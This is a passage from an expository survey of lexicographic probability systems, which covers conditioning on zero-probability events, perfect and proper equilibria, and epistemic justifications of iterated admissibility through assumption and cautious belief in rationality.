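The 1989 overview sketches a proof for ranked utilities, and the same idea works for ranked beliefs. Each option is a list of payoffs, one per state. Whenever the chooser prefers *x* to *y*, the payoffs of *x* minus those of *y* form a favourable difference. By independence, adding two favourable differences or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. A standard theorem of geometry then gives each state a weight such that no favourable difference has a negative weighted total and at least one has a positive total. Scaled to add up to one, these weights are the primary layer.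 If some favourable differences total exactly zero, applying the theorem to those alone gives the next layer, and so on. Each round has fewer dimensions than the last, so no more layers are needed than there are states.

For Ann, a difference is a pair of numbers, one for L and one for R. Under her layered belief, it is favourable if the number for L is positive, or if the number for L is zero and the number for R is positive. The first round gives all the weight to L. Only the differences with a zero for L remain, and the next round gives all the weight to R.

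The payoff scale is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and the primary layer is unique among the shortest LPSs that generate the same preferences. Later layers are less definite, so their numbers should not be read as ordinary degrees of belief. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, gives the example of (*p*₁, *p*₂), which ranks all options in the same way as (*p*₁, ½*p*₁ + ½*p*₂). The second layer matters only after a tie under *p*₁, and blending some *p*₁ into it adds the same amount to both tied options. In the die example, the second layer could give each face 1/12 and each edge 1/24, and at *v* = 1 the bet that includes the edges would still rank higher, by 7/12 to 1/12.

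To see that admissibility follows, suppose *x* never does worse than *y* and does better in state *s*. Then the expected payoff of *x* is at least as high as that of *y* in every layer, and strictly higher in the first layer that gives *s* a positive probability. The chooser therefore prefers *x*, at that layer or an earlier one.

### Learning something that had probability zero

An LPS also solves the problem of dividing zero by zero. When the chooser learns that an event *S* has happened, the rule is:

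1. Drop every layer that gives *S* probability zero.
2. In each layer that remains, divide the probability of each state in *S* by the probability of *S*, and set all other states to zero.
3. Keep the remaining layers in their old order.

A full-support LPS always has at least one layer left after the first step.

The writer with one copy of the manuscript illustrates the rule. Suppose the primary layer gives probability 1 to the disk working, and the second layer gives probability 3/4 to a failure that a repair shop can undo and 1/4 to one that it cannot. If the disk fails, which the primary layer gave no chance, the writer discards that layer and uses the second with its probabilities unchanged. If the shop charges 2 whether or not the repair succeeds and the manuscript is worth 10, attempting a repair is worth ¾ · 10 − 2 = 5.5 and giving up is worth 0, so the writer pays for the attempt.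 If the two probabilities were reversed, the attempt would be worth only 0.5, and at any chance of success below 1/5 it would not be worth making.

Surprising news can leave part of the primary layer in place. If someone reports that the die is not showing any face from 2 to 6, only face 1 remains in that layer. Dividing 1/6 by 1/6 gives it probability one, and the edges and corners stay in the layers behind it.

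Blume and colleagues prove that this rule agrees with the chooser's original preferences. We can find what the chooser prefers given *S* by comparing two options that have the same results whenever *S* fails. Those results cancel in every layer. Layers that give *S* no probability produce ties, so dropping them changes nothing, and dividing each remaining layer by the probability it gives *S* does not change which option ranks higher. A plan that was best at the start therefore remains best after any surprise, as backward induction requires.

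### Conditional probabilities and infinitesimals

Two older ideas also make sense of beliefs after an event of probability zero. One is to take conditional probability as basic. A conditional probability system has a separate distribution *p*(· | *S*) for every event *S* that could happen. Each distribution gives *S* itself probability one, and they fit together by the rule

*p*(*V* | *S*) = *p*(*V* | *T*) · *p*(*T* | *S*) whenever *V* is part of *T* and *T* is part of *S*.

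In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern (2018) traces conditional probability systems to Karl Popper and de Finetti in the 1930s. If there are finitely many states, each such system corresponds to exactly one lexicographic probability system whose layers do not overlap. The first layer covers the smallest event that has probability one. Each later layer covers the smallest event that has probability one given that all the earlier events fail, until no states are left.

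An LPS whose layers overlap can express more than one whose layers don't. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails in the primary layer, and is certain to land heads in the second. The chooser prefers a bet that pays $1 on heads to one that pays $1 on tails, but prefers a bet that pays $1.01 on tails to either. Halpern uses a case like this to show that no conditional probability system yields the same preferences.

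The two approaches also use the same beliefs differently. With a conditional probability system, the writer could believe that the disk will certainly work and that a failure, if it happens, would be repairable with probability 3/4. These beliefs are enough to decide about the repair, but they give no reason to make a second copy beforehand, because the beliefs about failures apply only after one has happened. Blume and colleagues note that the preferences behind such systems in Roger Myerson's work need not satisfy admissibility. With an LPS, the writer uses the later layers whenever the earlier ones leave a tie, even if nothing surprising has happened.

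The other idea is to use infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If ε is one of them, the layers *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ turn into a single distribution:

(1 − ε − ε²)*p*₁ + ε*p*₂ + ε²*p*₃.

Ann then gives R the probability ε. Playing D for a prize of 1,000 is worth 1,000ε, which is still smaller than any ordinary positive number, while U is worth 1 − ε. The usual formulas for expected payoffs and conditional probabilities still apply. Halpern proves that with finitely many states, every LPS has an equivalent infinitesimal distribution and vice versa, where "equivalent" means that they rank all bets the same way. The choice of infinitesimal doesn't affect the ranking.

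With infinitely many states, conditional probability systems still match a class of LPSs if all the probabilities are countably additive, but not in general otherwise. Countable additivity means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Infinitesimal distributions are more general than LPSs with or without this condition. Halpern points out that these differences matter even for finite games, because a model of what players believe about each other's beliefs can require infinitely many states.

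Layers and infinitesimals also share the drawback that a sequence of beliefs that all favour one bet can converge to a belief that favours another. Suppose three states have probabilities 1/3 − 1/*n*, 1/3 − ε, and the remainder, where ε is infinitesimal. For every whole number *n*, the second state is more probable than the first, because 1/*n* is larger than ε, so each belief favours a bet on the second state. But as *n* grows, the first probability approaches 1/3, which is larger than 1/3 − ε, so the limiting belief favours a bet on the first. Halpern warns that proofs in game theory often depend on continuity, including the proof that a Nash equilibrium exists, although he knows of none that this failure of continuity would invalidate.

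### Must every possibility have a positive probability?

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person may give probability zero to something they regard as possible. The requirement that forbids this is called regularity. One argument for it is that someone who gives a possibility no weight may accept a weakly dominated option. Another is that they cannot learn that the possibility is true by using Bayes' rule, which never raises a probability of zero.

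Regularity can be hard to satisfy when there are too many possibilities. Halpern discusses an example due to Robert Stalnaker, in which someone picks a natural number and every number seems equally likely. If each had the same positive probability, that probability would be more than 1/*N* for some large *N*, and any *N* of the numbers would together have a probability above one, which is impossible. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would satisfy regularity, but they favour some numbers for no reason. For a point chosen from a continuous line, even unequal probabilities fail. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and continuing in this way never covers every point on the line.

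The defender can reply by using infinitesimals. If each natural number has infinitesimal probability ε, a set of *n* numbers has probability *n*ε, so a bet on "1 or 2" is better than a bet on "1", as admissibility requires, and no number is favoured. An LPS can't reproduce this ranking, because the first layer to give any single number a positive probability would have to give every number the same one, which leads back to the original contradiction.

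But this reply makes it harder to add up infinitely many probabilities. The sequence ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on never exceeds 1, yet it has no least upper bound, so the ordinary method doesn't work. Halpern has to adopt a special definition of a limit to define countable additivity.

Those who reject regularity can instead follow Popper and de Finetti and give each number probability zero, but give 1 and 2 probability one half each, conditional on the number being 1 or 2. This handles learning but not choice, because a bet on "1" and a bet on "1 or 2" are still worth the same in advance.

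When there are finitely many states, a layered belief satisfies most of the demands of both supporters and opponents of regularity. A state can have probability zero in the primary layer, as opponents would allow, and positive probability in a later one, which is enough for admissibility and learning. Stalnaker's example shows that this compromise does not extend to every infinite case. Where it fails, we seem to have to choose between unfamiliar arithmetic and some loss of caution.

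### Layers and trembling hands

Before LPSs, game theorists handled neglected possibilities by imagining small mistakes, or "trembles". In a perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. It must also remain a best reply when the others make every possible mistake with some small probability, for at least one sequence of such probabilities that shrinks to zero. Myerson's proper equilibrium of 1978 adds that players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones.

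In their work on equilibrium, Blume and colleagues show that trembles and layers are two descriptions of the same thing. Given an LPS, blend its layers into one distribution,

(1 − *r*₁)*p*₁ + *r*₁[(1 − *r*₂)*p*₂ + *r*₂[(1 − *r*₃)*p*₃ + …]],

and let the weights *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on shrink towards zero. For any finite set of options, one can choose the weights so that every blend along the way preserves all the strict preferences of the LPS. In the other direction, any sequence of distributions over finitely many states contains a subsequence that has this form for a single LPS.

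A perfect equilibrium between two players is a Nash equilibrium that full-support LPSs can justify, with the primary layer of each player's LPS matching the other player's actual strategy. A proper equilibrium also requires the layers to respect the other player's preferences. If Bob strictly prefers one of his strategies to another, Ann must treat the preferred one as infinitely more likely by placing it in an earlier layer.

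Their example is the following game, with Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays C | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann plays M | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann plays B | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The Nash equilibria are T with L, M with C, and B with R. T with L is not perfect, because M weakly dominates T and C weakly dominates L.

M with C is a perfect equilibrium. Suppose Ann is certain of C in her first layer, L in her second and R in her third. Her list is (2, 1, 2) for M and (2, 0, 3) for B, so she prefers M, which has the higher payoff in the second layer. Bob can reason in the same way about C. But Ann's layers don't respect Bob's preferences. If Bob is sure of M in his first layer, he gets 2 from R and only 1 from L, so Ann ought to put R before L. Her lists then become (2, 2, 1) for M and (2, 3, 0) for B, and she switches to B. Only B with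 R is a proper equilibrium. Iterated admissibility gives the same answer here, since it deletes T and L in the first round and M and C in the next.

In some games, the layers have to overlap. In another of their examples, Bob never plays one of his three strategies in the only equilibrium, and Ann randomises between two of hers, so she must be indifferent between them. If her second layer puts all its probability on Bob's unused strategy, she is no longer indifferent and the equilibrium fails. The second layer must also give some probability to a strategy that Bob does use, in proportions that keep her indifferent.

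Layered probabilities help equilibrium theory mostly by making it simpler. Lee (2013), in *Conditional Beliefs and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes them as a simpler way to characterise these equilibria than infinite sequences of probabilities.

With three or more players, the others' mistakes may or may not be independent. Suppose Ann faces Bob and Carol, who each slip with infinitesimal probability ε. If the slips are independent, both happen with probability ε². Ann's first layer is that nobody slips, her second is that exactly one of them does, and her third is that both do. If both slip with probability ε³ instead, the slips are not independent, because a joint slip is far rarer than the separate probabilities would imply. But the layers stay the same, and so does the ranking of every bet. Halpern uses an example with these probabilities to show that two beliefs can lead to the same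 choices even when only one of them treats the mistakes as independent.

There are at least three ways to define independence for layered beliefs:

- some equivalent infinitesimal distribution is a product of separate distributions, one for each player
- learning what one player did never changes Ann's ranking of bets on the others
- the primary layer is a product of separate distributions.

These definitions of independence are equivalent for ordinary probabilities, but for layered ones each is weaker than the one above it. To obtain Selten's perfect equilibrium with more than two players, Blume and colleagues have to require the most demanding definition and also assume that any two players hold the same beliefs about a third. They concede that such strong independence may not be totally compelling as a principle of individual choice. If they drop both requirements, they get every Nash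 equilibrium in which no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

### What the layers add

Under the dictionary rule, a person takes a precaution only if it doesn't lower the first-layer payoff. In the manuscript example, the two-copy list is (10, 10) and the one-copy list is (10, 0), so the writer makes a second copy. If that copy costs 0.01, its list becomes (9.99, 9.99) and the writer keeps only one. The writer would still keep only one if the manuscript were a thousand times more valuable, because the loss would still be in the second layer. The same feature of the rule stops Ann from gambling on R for a prize of 1,000.

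Disks fail at rates that people can estimate, so a sensible writer would put failure in the primary layer with a small ordinary probability. Lower layers suit possibilities that the chooser has a reason to subordinate completely to others, not ones that are merely rare. The mathematics does not distinguish the two cases, and a chooser who confuses them will ignore real risks whenever avoiding them requires even a slight sacrifice.

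A more basic doubt is whether layers change what a chooser may do. Suppose *x* is the best of finitely many options under a full-support LPS, and blend the layers as for trembles. Any option ranked below *x* ties with it until some layer, where it has a lower expected utility. Later layers cannot offset that difference if their weights are small enough. Because there are finitely many options, one set of weights works for all of them, and the blend is an ordinary full-support belief under which *x* is best. Conversely, any ordinary full-support belief is an LPS with one layer. Full-support layered beliefs therefore justify exactly the same options as ordinary full-support beliefs, namely the admissible ones.

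So nobody could tell from a single decision whether Ann's beliefs had layers. If she turns down D at every prize in some finite set, an ordinary full-support belief with a small enough probability for R explains all her refusals. But no single belief of that kind explains refusing *every* prize, however large, as her LPS implies she would.

The stronger reason for using layers is that they avoid the inclusion-exclusion problem, because Ann can be certain of L in her primary layer without excluding R.

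The theory does not determine which possibilities go in which layer. Ann could put R in her primary layer and L in her second. This LPS also has full support and satisfies all the axioms, but her list is now (1, 0) for D and (0, 1) for U, so she plays D. In an equilibrium, Bob's actual strategy fixes her primary layer. Outside equilibrium, the order must come from her beliefs about Bob's reasons. Brandenburger and colleagues obtain it by having her *assume* that he is rational, which in their technical sense means that she considers his being rational infinitely more likely than his not being rational, but does not rule out the latter.

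## What a player must believe about the others to justify each round

After the first round of iterated admissibility, a player loses a strategy only because the opponent has already lost some. To justify the later rounds, we have to say what a player believes about the opponent's reasoning. In the game between Ann and Bob, Samuelson found that Ann seemed to have to exclude R because she trusted Bob, yet include it because she was cautious. Brandenburger and colleagues keep Ann fully cautious but weaken her trust in Bob.

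### Trust without exclusion

In the usual sense, Ann believes an event if the event not occurring is null for her, meaning that nothing about that case affects her preferences. She cannot believe in this sense that Bob will avoid R. Even with L in her first layer and R in her second, R is not null, because she would prefer D to U if she learned that Bob had played R.

Brandenburger and colleagues define the weaker notion, assumption, as follows. Suppose there are finitely many states, and a player has a full-support LPS whose layers do not overlap. The player assumes an event *E* if there is some layer *j* such that

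- every layer up to and including *j* gives *E* probability one
- every later layer gives *E* probability zero.

Ann assumes that Bob plays L, with *j* = 1.

Assumption can also be described in terms of preferences. If someone assumes *E* and strictly prefers one option to another given *E*, she prefers it overall. States outside *E* matter only when *E* leaves a tie. She must also be able to strictly prefer one option to another given any part of *E*, so she can't assume an event while ignoring some of the ways it could happen.

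### Types and the ladder of assumptions

Whether Bob is rational depends on his beliefs as well as his strategy, so Ann needs beliefs about his beliefs. A type structure represents these by listing each player's possible types and giving each of Ann's types an LPS over pairs of Bob's strategies and types. Each of Bob's types likewise has an LPS over pairs of Ann's strategies and types. Because Bob's types have beliefs about Ann's types, a single LPS covers what Ann believes about Bob's choice, his beliefs, his beliefs about her beliefs, and so on.

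Brandenburger and colleagues call a strategy-type pair rational if the type's LPS has full support and the strategy is best under that LPS by the dictionary rule. A player can therefore be irrational by choosing a strategy that isn't best, or by choosing the best strategy under an LPS that lacks full support.

Each player faces an infinite sequence of conditions. Ann meets the first if she is rational, and the second if she also assumes that Bob is rational. To meet the third, she must also assume that Bob meets the second, meaning that he is rational and assumes that she is. The sequence continues in the same way, and Bob's conditions mirror Ann's. If both players meet every condition, there is common assumption of rationality.

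One type for each player is enough for Ann and Bob to meet the condition at every level. Ann's type has L in its first layer and R in its second, and Bob's has U in its first and D in its second. The only rational choices are then U for Ann and L for Bob. Each player's first layer contains exactly the other's rational choice, so each assumes that the other is rational, and the same holds at every higher level. By contrast, Samuelson's assumption of common knowledge had no solution in this game.

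With infinitely many types, assumption needs a further condition. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) defend it with an example in the *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"*. Bob's types are the numbers from 0 to 1, and he has three strategies, L, C and R. Every type can rationally play L, only type 0 can rationally play C, and none can rationally play R. Ann's first layer spreads probability evenly over all types playing L, and her second spreads it evenly over all types playing C or R. The first layer gives Bob's rationality probability one and the second gives it zero, so the two conditions above hold. But type 0 playing C has probability zero in both layers, so Ann makes no allowance for a rational Bob who plays C.

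The extra condition excludes this belief. It uses open sets, which describe which types count as close to one another. If an open set overlaps the event that Ann assumes, some layer must give the overlap positive probability. Here the set of all pairs in which Bob plays C is open, and at type 0 it overlaps the event that he is rational. The extra condition later causes the trouble with common assumption.

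### Assuming the specific but not the general

A player can assume an event without assuming a broader event that contains it. Certainty works differently, since anyone who is certain that it will rain is also certain that it will rain or snow. In an example from Brandenburger and colleagues, the states are all the numbers from 0 to 1, plus the numbers 2 and 3. The first layer is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second gives 2 and 3 a probability of one half each. A player with this LPS assumes that the number is above 0 and at most 1. She does not assume the broader event that also includes 2, because the second layer gives this event probability one half, which is neither one nor zero.

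Two bets show why. One pays 1 if the number is 2, and the other pays 2 if it is 3. Given the broader event, she prefers the bet on 2, since 3 is then impossible. Overall she prefers the bet on 3, because its expected payoff in her second layer is 1, compared with ½ for the bet on 2. She therefore cannot safely decide on the basis of the broader event alone. To take 2 into account she has to consult her second layer, which also contains 3.

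Assuming an event does not imply assuming a broader one, so the condition at each level has to be stated separately. Ann might assume that Bob is rational *and* assumes that she is rational, without assuming the broader event that Bob is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues think a good definition should require both. However, if Ann assumes each of several events, she also assumes that all of them hold. So if she meets the condition at every level, she assumes the single event that Bob does too.

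### Self-admissible sets

Common assumption of rationality sounds like the condition that should lead to iterated admissibility. In general it leads to something more permissive. Brandenburger and colleagues call a set of strategies for Ann together with a set for Bob self-admissible if, for each player,

- every strategy in the player's set is admissible in the whole game
- every strategy in the set is also admissible when the opponent is limited to the opponent's set
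- if a strategy in the set always gives the player the same expected payoff as some random mixture, every strategy in that mixture belongs to the set too.

"Admissibility in Games" proves that in any type structure, the strategies that players can choose under common assumption of rationality form a self-admissible set. Conversely, every self-admissible set arises this way in some type structure.

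The proof uses the full-support lemma twice. If Ann is on every rung, she assumes that Bob is too, so her layers up to some *j* cover exactly the strategies he might then play. Her strategy is best under the whole LPS and also under the layers up to *j* alone. Blending all the layers gives an ordinary belief that covers every strategy of Bob's, and blending only those up to *j* gives one that covers just the strategies he might play. Applying the lemma to these two beliefs gives the first two properties. The third holds because if a best strategy matches the average of several others, each of those others must be equally good.

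The proof of the converse starts from a self-admissible set and gives Ann one type for each strategy in her part of it. By the lemma, each type's first-layer belief can put positive probability on every strategy in Bob's part, and its second-layer belief on every strategy he has. The proof then pairs the strategies in each layer with suitable types of Bob's, and gives each player one more type, whose belief lacks full support.

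The strategies that survive iterated admissibility form a self-admissible set, so every finite game has at least one. A game can have other self-admissible sets, which need not overlap with this one. Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, illustrate this with the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Ann can stay at home, or go out to a concert or a football match. Bob chooses between the concert and the match without knowing what she has done.

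| | Bob at the concert | Bob at the match |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at home | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann at the concert | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann at the match | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Staying at home is always better for Ann than going to the match, so the first round removes the match for her. The concert then weakly dominates the match for Bob. Once the concert is Bob's only remaining option, Ann prefers the concert to staying at home, so iterated admissibility leaves both of them at the concert.

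But common assumption of rationality also allows Ann to stay at home while Bob goes to the match. In one example, each player has a single type. Ann's first layer has Bob at the match and her second has him at the concert. Her payoff lists are (2, 2) for home, (0, 3) for the concert and (1, 0) for the match, so she stays at home. Bob's three layers have Ann at home, then at the match, then at the concert. His payoff lists are (2, 3, 0) for the match and (2, 0, 1) for the concert, so he goes to the match. Each player's first layer contains only the other's rational choice, so each is rational, assumes the other is rational, assumes the other assumes this, and so on at every level.

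Going to the match and going to the concert are both irrational for Ann's only type, and assumption does not rank irrational choices against each other. Bob's second layer can therefore have Ann going to the match, even though she would never do well by going.

The result changes if we add a second type for Ann whose first layer has Bob at the concert. This type rationally goes to the concert, whereas no type could rationally go to the match. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must now consider her being at the concert before her being at the match, so he goes to the concert. If Ann assumes that he reasons like this, she goes there too. Brandenburger and colleagues make the corresponding change in a game with the same pattern of self-admissible sets.

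This is an example of forward induction, in which a player infers someone's plans from what they have given up. Ann gives up a sure 2 by going out, which makes sense only if she hopes for 3. Proper equilibrium rests on a different principle, which requires Bob to rank Ann's mistakes by how much they lower her payoff. In the version with one type each, his layers already satisfy that requirement. Under Ann's first layer, the match gives her 1 and the concert gives her 0, so Bob is right to treat the match as the milder mistake. His choice changes when he allows for the possibility that Ann has different hopes.

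Whether Bob should allow for that possibility depends on what he knows about Ann. Brandenburger and colleagues interpret a small type structure as the context of a game, meaning what the players have experienced beforehand. If Bob has known Ann long enough to be convinced that she never expects to find him at the concert, the version with one type describes their situation, and she can reasonably stay at home. Iterated admissibility is then the wrong prediction, although both players are cautious and neither has made a mistake.

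### One more round for each level of assumption

To obtain iterated admissibility, Brandenburger and colleagues use a complete type structure, which contains a type for every full-support LPS over the opponent's strategies and types, and at least one type without full support. Such a structure represents a game without any context to narrow down what the players might believe. They prove that in this structure, rationality with *m* levels of assumption allows exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds of simultaneous deletion.

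In the game where two sellers each ask a price from 1 to 4, the rounds removed 4, 3 and 2 in turn. A rational seller never asks 4, and each of the other prices is rational for some type. So if Ann assumes that Bob is rational, her layers up to some *j* must give positive probability to his asking 3, 2 and 1, but none to his asking 4, and she does not ask 3. If she also assumes that Bob is rational and assumes she is rational, still earlier layers give positive probability to 2 and 1 only, and she asks 1.

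The general proof that only survivors remain works the same way. Suppose Bob's strategies on rung *m* are those that survive *m* rounds. If Ann assumes that he is on that rung, blending her early layers gives a belief that covers exactly those strategies, so by the lemma her own strategy survives another round.

The proof must also show that every surviving strategy is possible. If a strategy of Ann's survives *m* + 1 rounds, the lemma provides a series of beliefs, and the strategy is best under each of them. The first belief covers all of Bob's strategies, the next covers only those that survive one round, and so on up to *m* rounds. Ordering these beliefs from narrowest to broadest gives an LPS under which Ann's strategy is best in every layer. A complete structure has a type with such an LPS. The same strategy of Bob's can appear in several layers, but each layer pairs it with different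 types, so the layers do not overlap.

This construction needs types of Bob's that reach one rung but not the next. That is why the structure must include a type without full support, for which every strategy is irrational. Catonini and De Vito use one of the 2008 paper's examples to show what this involves. Its payoffs for Ann are the ones from the game that Heifetz and colleagues used to criticise iterated admissibility:

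| | Bob plays a | Bob plays b | Bob plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays x | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ann plays y | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ann plays z | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In this version, Bob gets 0 from *a* and 1 from either *b* or *c*, whatever Ann does. Iterated admissibility deletes *a* and keeps everything else, including *z*. If Bob doesn't play *a*, *z* can at most tie with Ann's other strategies, so the first layer of Ann's belief that includes *a* has to break the tie in favour of *z*. A layer that gives *a* and *c* probability one half each does this, since *z* then has an expected payoff of 2.5 and the others have 2.

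But if Ann assumes that Bob is rational, that layer can contain only irrational Bobs. A Bob who plays *c* has chosen as well as he can, so he counts as irrational only if his own belief leaves out some possibility. Ann can therefore justify *z* only by imagining a Bob who is not cautious and happens to play *c*. Brandenburger and colleagues argue that if Ann considers everything possible, she should consider it possible that Bob is not cautious. This is a good reason to let her imagine incautious types, but it seems a weaker reason for her choice to depend on which strategy she imagines them playing.

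The theorem also depends on assumption covering more than the first layer. If Ann has to be certain of Bob's rationality only in her first layer, we get Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure instead, which is one round of weak deletion followed by rounds of strict deletion. In the price game, Ann could then believe that Bob asks 2 in her first layer, 3 in her second, 4 in her third and 1 in her last. Her expected payoffs, layer by layer, are (1, 2, 2, 0) for asking 2 and (1, 1, 1, ½) for asking 1, so she asks 2. Bob can hold the same beliefs about her. Assumption rules out these beliefs because it makes each player rank rational prices, including 1, ahead of 4.

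### Why the layers run out

Iterated admissibility ends after finitely many rounds in any finite game, so a fixed number of levels of assumption is enough for each game. Brandenburger and colleagues found that common assumption of rationality, which includes every level, cannot serve as a single condition for iterated admissibility in every game in the complete structures they had constructed. If such a structure is also continuous, so that types close to each other hold beliefs close to each other, and at least one player's choice of strategy can affect that player's own payoff, no state satisfies common assumption of rationality.

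The reason is that each player has a finite list of layers. In such a structure, each new round always excludes some of Bob's types that met the conditions of all earlier rounds. Ann must give these excluded types positive probability somewhere, or she would neglect part of an earlier set of types that she assumes. She cannot put them in the layers reserved for later rounds, which exclude them. Each round therefore requires another layer, more likely than the last, until Ann reaches her first layer and has none left for the next round.

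This happens even in the game between Ann and Bob, where one level of assumption is enough to leave only U and L. The set of types that satisfy each further condition keeps shrinking, even though the set of Bob's possible strategies stops shrinking almost at once. Any particular finite game can therefore still be analyzed, but in these structures no single condition on the players' reasoning works for every game.

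Battigalli and Siniscalchi's similar theory for games with several moves does not have this difficulty. It uses conditional probability systems and strong belief. A player strongly believes an event if she gives it probability one after every observation consistent with it. She can strongly believe every level of the hierarchy at once, even in a complete structure.

Brandenburger and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in what counts as an observation. They prove that some conditional probability system can strongly believe every event in a shrinking series if and only if each possible observation either is consistent with all the events together or has a last event with which it is consistent. In Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theory, the observations are points that play might reach, and they meet this condition. With full-support layered beliefs, every open set of strategies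 and types implicitly counts as an observation. One of these sets is consistent with each rung separately but not with all of them together, so the condition fails. Nobody could observe such a set during a game, which suggests that the impossibility comes more from the mathematics of infinite type spaces than from any limit on reasoning.

### Repairs that change the mathematics of types

Lee (2009), in *Epistemic Foundations of Iterated Admissibility*, showed that common assumption of rationality is possible in some complete structures, as H. Jerome Keisler had done independently earlier that year. Their structures are not continuous, but Lee points out that it is easy to make the link between types and beliefs continuous by counting more sets of types as open, without changing any type's probabilities. The impossibility result then applies, and no state satisfies common assumption any longer.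 Full support is harder to achieve with more open sets, so some types that used to be cautious no longer qualify.

*Common assumption of rationality*, by Keisler and Lee, shows that every complete structure in which common assumption is possible has the same types and beliefs as some complete continuous one. It also constructs a single structure that contains a suitable complete structure for every game, which supplies the game-independent condition that Brandenburger and colleagues lacked. This repair succeeds formally, but strangely, whether Ann and Bob can complete every round of reasoning still depends on which types count as neighbours, even though no bet on what they will do or believe would reveal the difference.

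Catonini and De Vito describe a different approach that Lee took later. A type's beliefs form a hierarchy: a belief about strategies, a belief about strategies and beliefs about strategies, and so on. Normally each belief has to agree with the one below it, layer by layer. Lee requires only that the preferences they represent agree. The number of layers can then grow without limit up the hierarchy, so they never run out, but no type structure can represent such a hierarchy.

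### Repairs that change what trust requires

Ann runs out of layers because she must allow for every part of an event she assumes, including differences between types that don't affect her payoffs. Catonini (2013) and Yang (2015) proposed a weaker notion of assumption, under which she only has to allow for every *strategy* consistent with the event. For example, if she assumes that Bob is on rung ten, she has to consider every strategy he could play there, but not every type of Bob who doesn't reach rung eleven. There are finitely many strategies, so a finite list of layers is enough. Catonini and De Vito report that this makes common assumption possible again.

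Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi dropped the requirement that layers must not overlap. According to Catonini and De Vito, the three argue that unrestricted layers suit this task better, and show that all the 2008 results have counterparts. Neither the link between levels and rounds nor the impossibility therefore depends on keeping the layers separate. The definition of assumption does have to change, because a later layer that overlaps an earlier one may repeat part of it without affecting any preference. Within the assumed event, each later layer must now be a weighted sum of the early layers, rather than giving the event probability zero.

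Catonini and De Vito go further and drop all conditions on the later layers. In their terms, a player *cautiously believes* an event if her layers up to some point give it probability one and together allow for every strategy consistent with it. They use Lo's (1999) notion of "infinitely more likely", in which a player holds *E* infinitely more likely than *F* if she would rather bet on *E* than on *F*, however large the prize for *F*. It doesn't matter whether *E* also appears in later layers.

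Common cautious belief in rationality gives exactly the strategies that survive iterated admissibility, in any type structure rich enough to contain a copy of every finite one. Such structures can be both complete and continuous. The proof first builds a finite structure that gives the right strategies at each round, and then copies it into the larger one. Ann's belief has enough layers for every round, because cautious belief in an event carries over to any broader event that allows the same strategies. Once the set of Bob's surviving strategies stops shrinking, the same early layers serve for all the remaining rounds.

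This also changes the justification for *z*. The layer that breaks the tie can contain a rational Bob who plays *c*, so Ann no longer has to imagine a careless one. Catonini and De Vito show that their result holds even if everyone is certain that everyone is cautious, certain that everyone else is certain of it, and so on. Their approach therefore seems the better way to justify a procedure for players who trust each other's caution.

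Their result still needs a rich type structure, and a complete structure may not be rich enough. For every finite game in which each player has at least two strategies, they construct a complete and continuous structure in which common cautious belief in rationality is impossible. A complete structure has a type for every belief about *its own types*, but it may lack some hierarchies of beliefs found in small, finite structures. In an arbitrary structure, common cautious belief again yields self-admissible sets, so Ann may still stay at home.

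### Justifications without layers

In *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, Halpern and Pass (2018) use only ordinary probabilities. Their conditions also form a series. At each step, a player must be rational, be certain that the others meet the previous condition, and give positive probability to every combination of the others' strategies consistent with that condition. A strategy survives *k* rounds exactly when, for each step up to *k*, there is a state in which the player chooses it and meets the condition for that step. Halpern and Pass do not need a complete structure, and for any *k* they construct a structure with finitely many states.

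The drawback of this simplicity is that Ann cannot meet the conditions for both steps at once. To meet the first, she must give both L and R positive probability. To meet the second, she must be certain that Bob has met the first, and so give R probability zero. In the theorem, U is a good choice for a cautious Ann in one state and for a trusting Ann in another, which is enough to describe which strategies survive. But the theorem does not explain how one person could be cautious and trusting at the same time, which was the problem Samuelson raised.

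Halpern and Pass also consider a stronger condition, meant to capture the idea that the other players' rationality is *all* a player knows about them. The player must give positive probability to every statement in a formal language that is consistent with the rationality she attributes to them, including statements about their beliefs. To model this, they use a very large structure with a state for every consistent collection of statements, and they show that it is complete. A natural interpretation of completeness is then that Ann knows Bob is rational and has no other information about him.

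Barelli and Galanis also avoid layered beliefs. In Catonini and De Vito's description of that work, each player has a list of preferences and uses the later ones to break ties. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin replace layers with sets of beliefs. Heifetz and colleagues keep layers, but their theory justifies their own procedure for demoting strategies, not iterated admissibility.

Some justifications come close to assuming the result. Stahl (1995) requires a player to treat a strategy eliminated in an earlier round as infinitely less likely than one that survives longer. Brandenburger and colleagues object because they want to derive this ranking instead of assuming it. Catonini and De Vito regard their own theory as a foundation for Stahl's.

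Ewerhart derives iterated admissibility from an attitude nearly opposite to caution. As Brandenburger and colleagues describe his theory, Ann gives a strategy of Bob's probability zero unless she can *prove* that he might play it. Ewerhart calls such players aggressive. They end up with the same strategies as players who never rule anything out, so someone who follows iterated admissibility need not be cautious.

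### How many rounds a player can rely on

The theorems all derive strategies from beliefs. None of them justifies Ann's beliefs about Bob, and each round requires further beliefs. In the game with the concert and the match, Ann needs to know only her own payoffs to avoid the match. For Bob to choose the concert, he must assume that Ann is rational and allow for the possibility that she hopes to meet him there. For Ann to choose the concert, she must assume that Bob does both.

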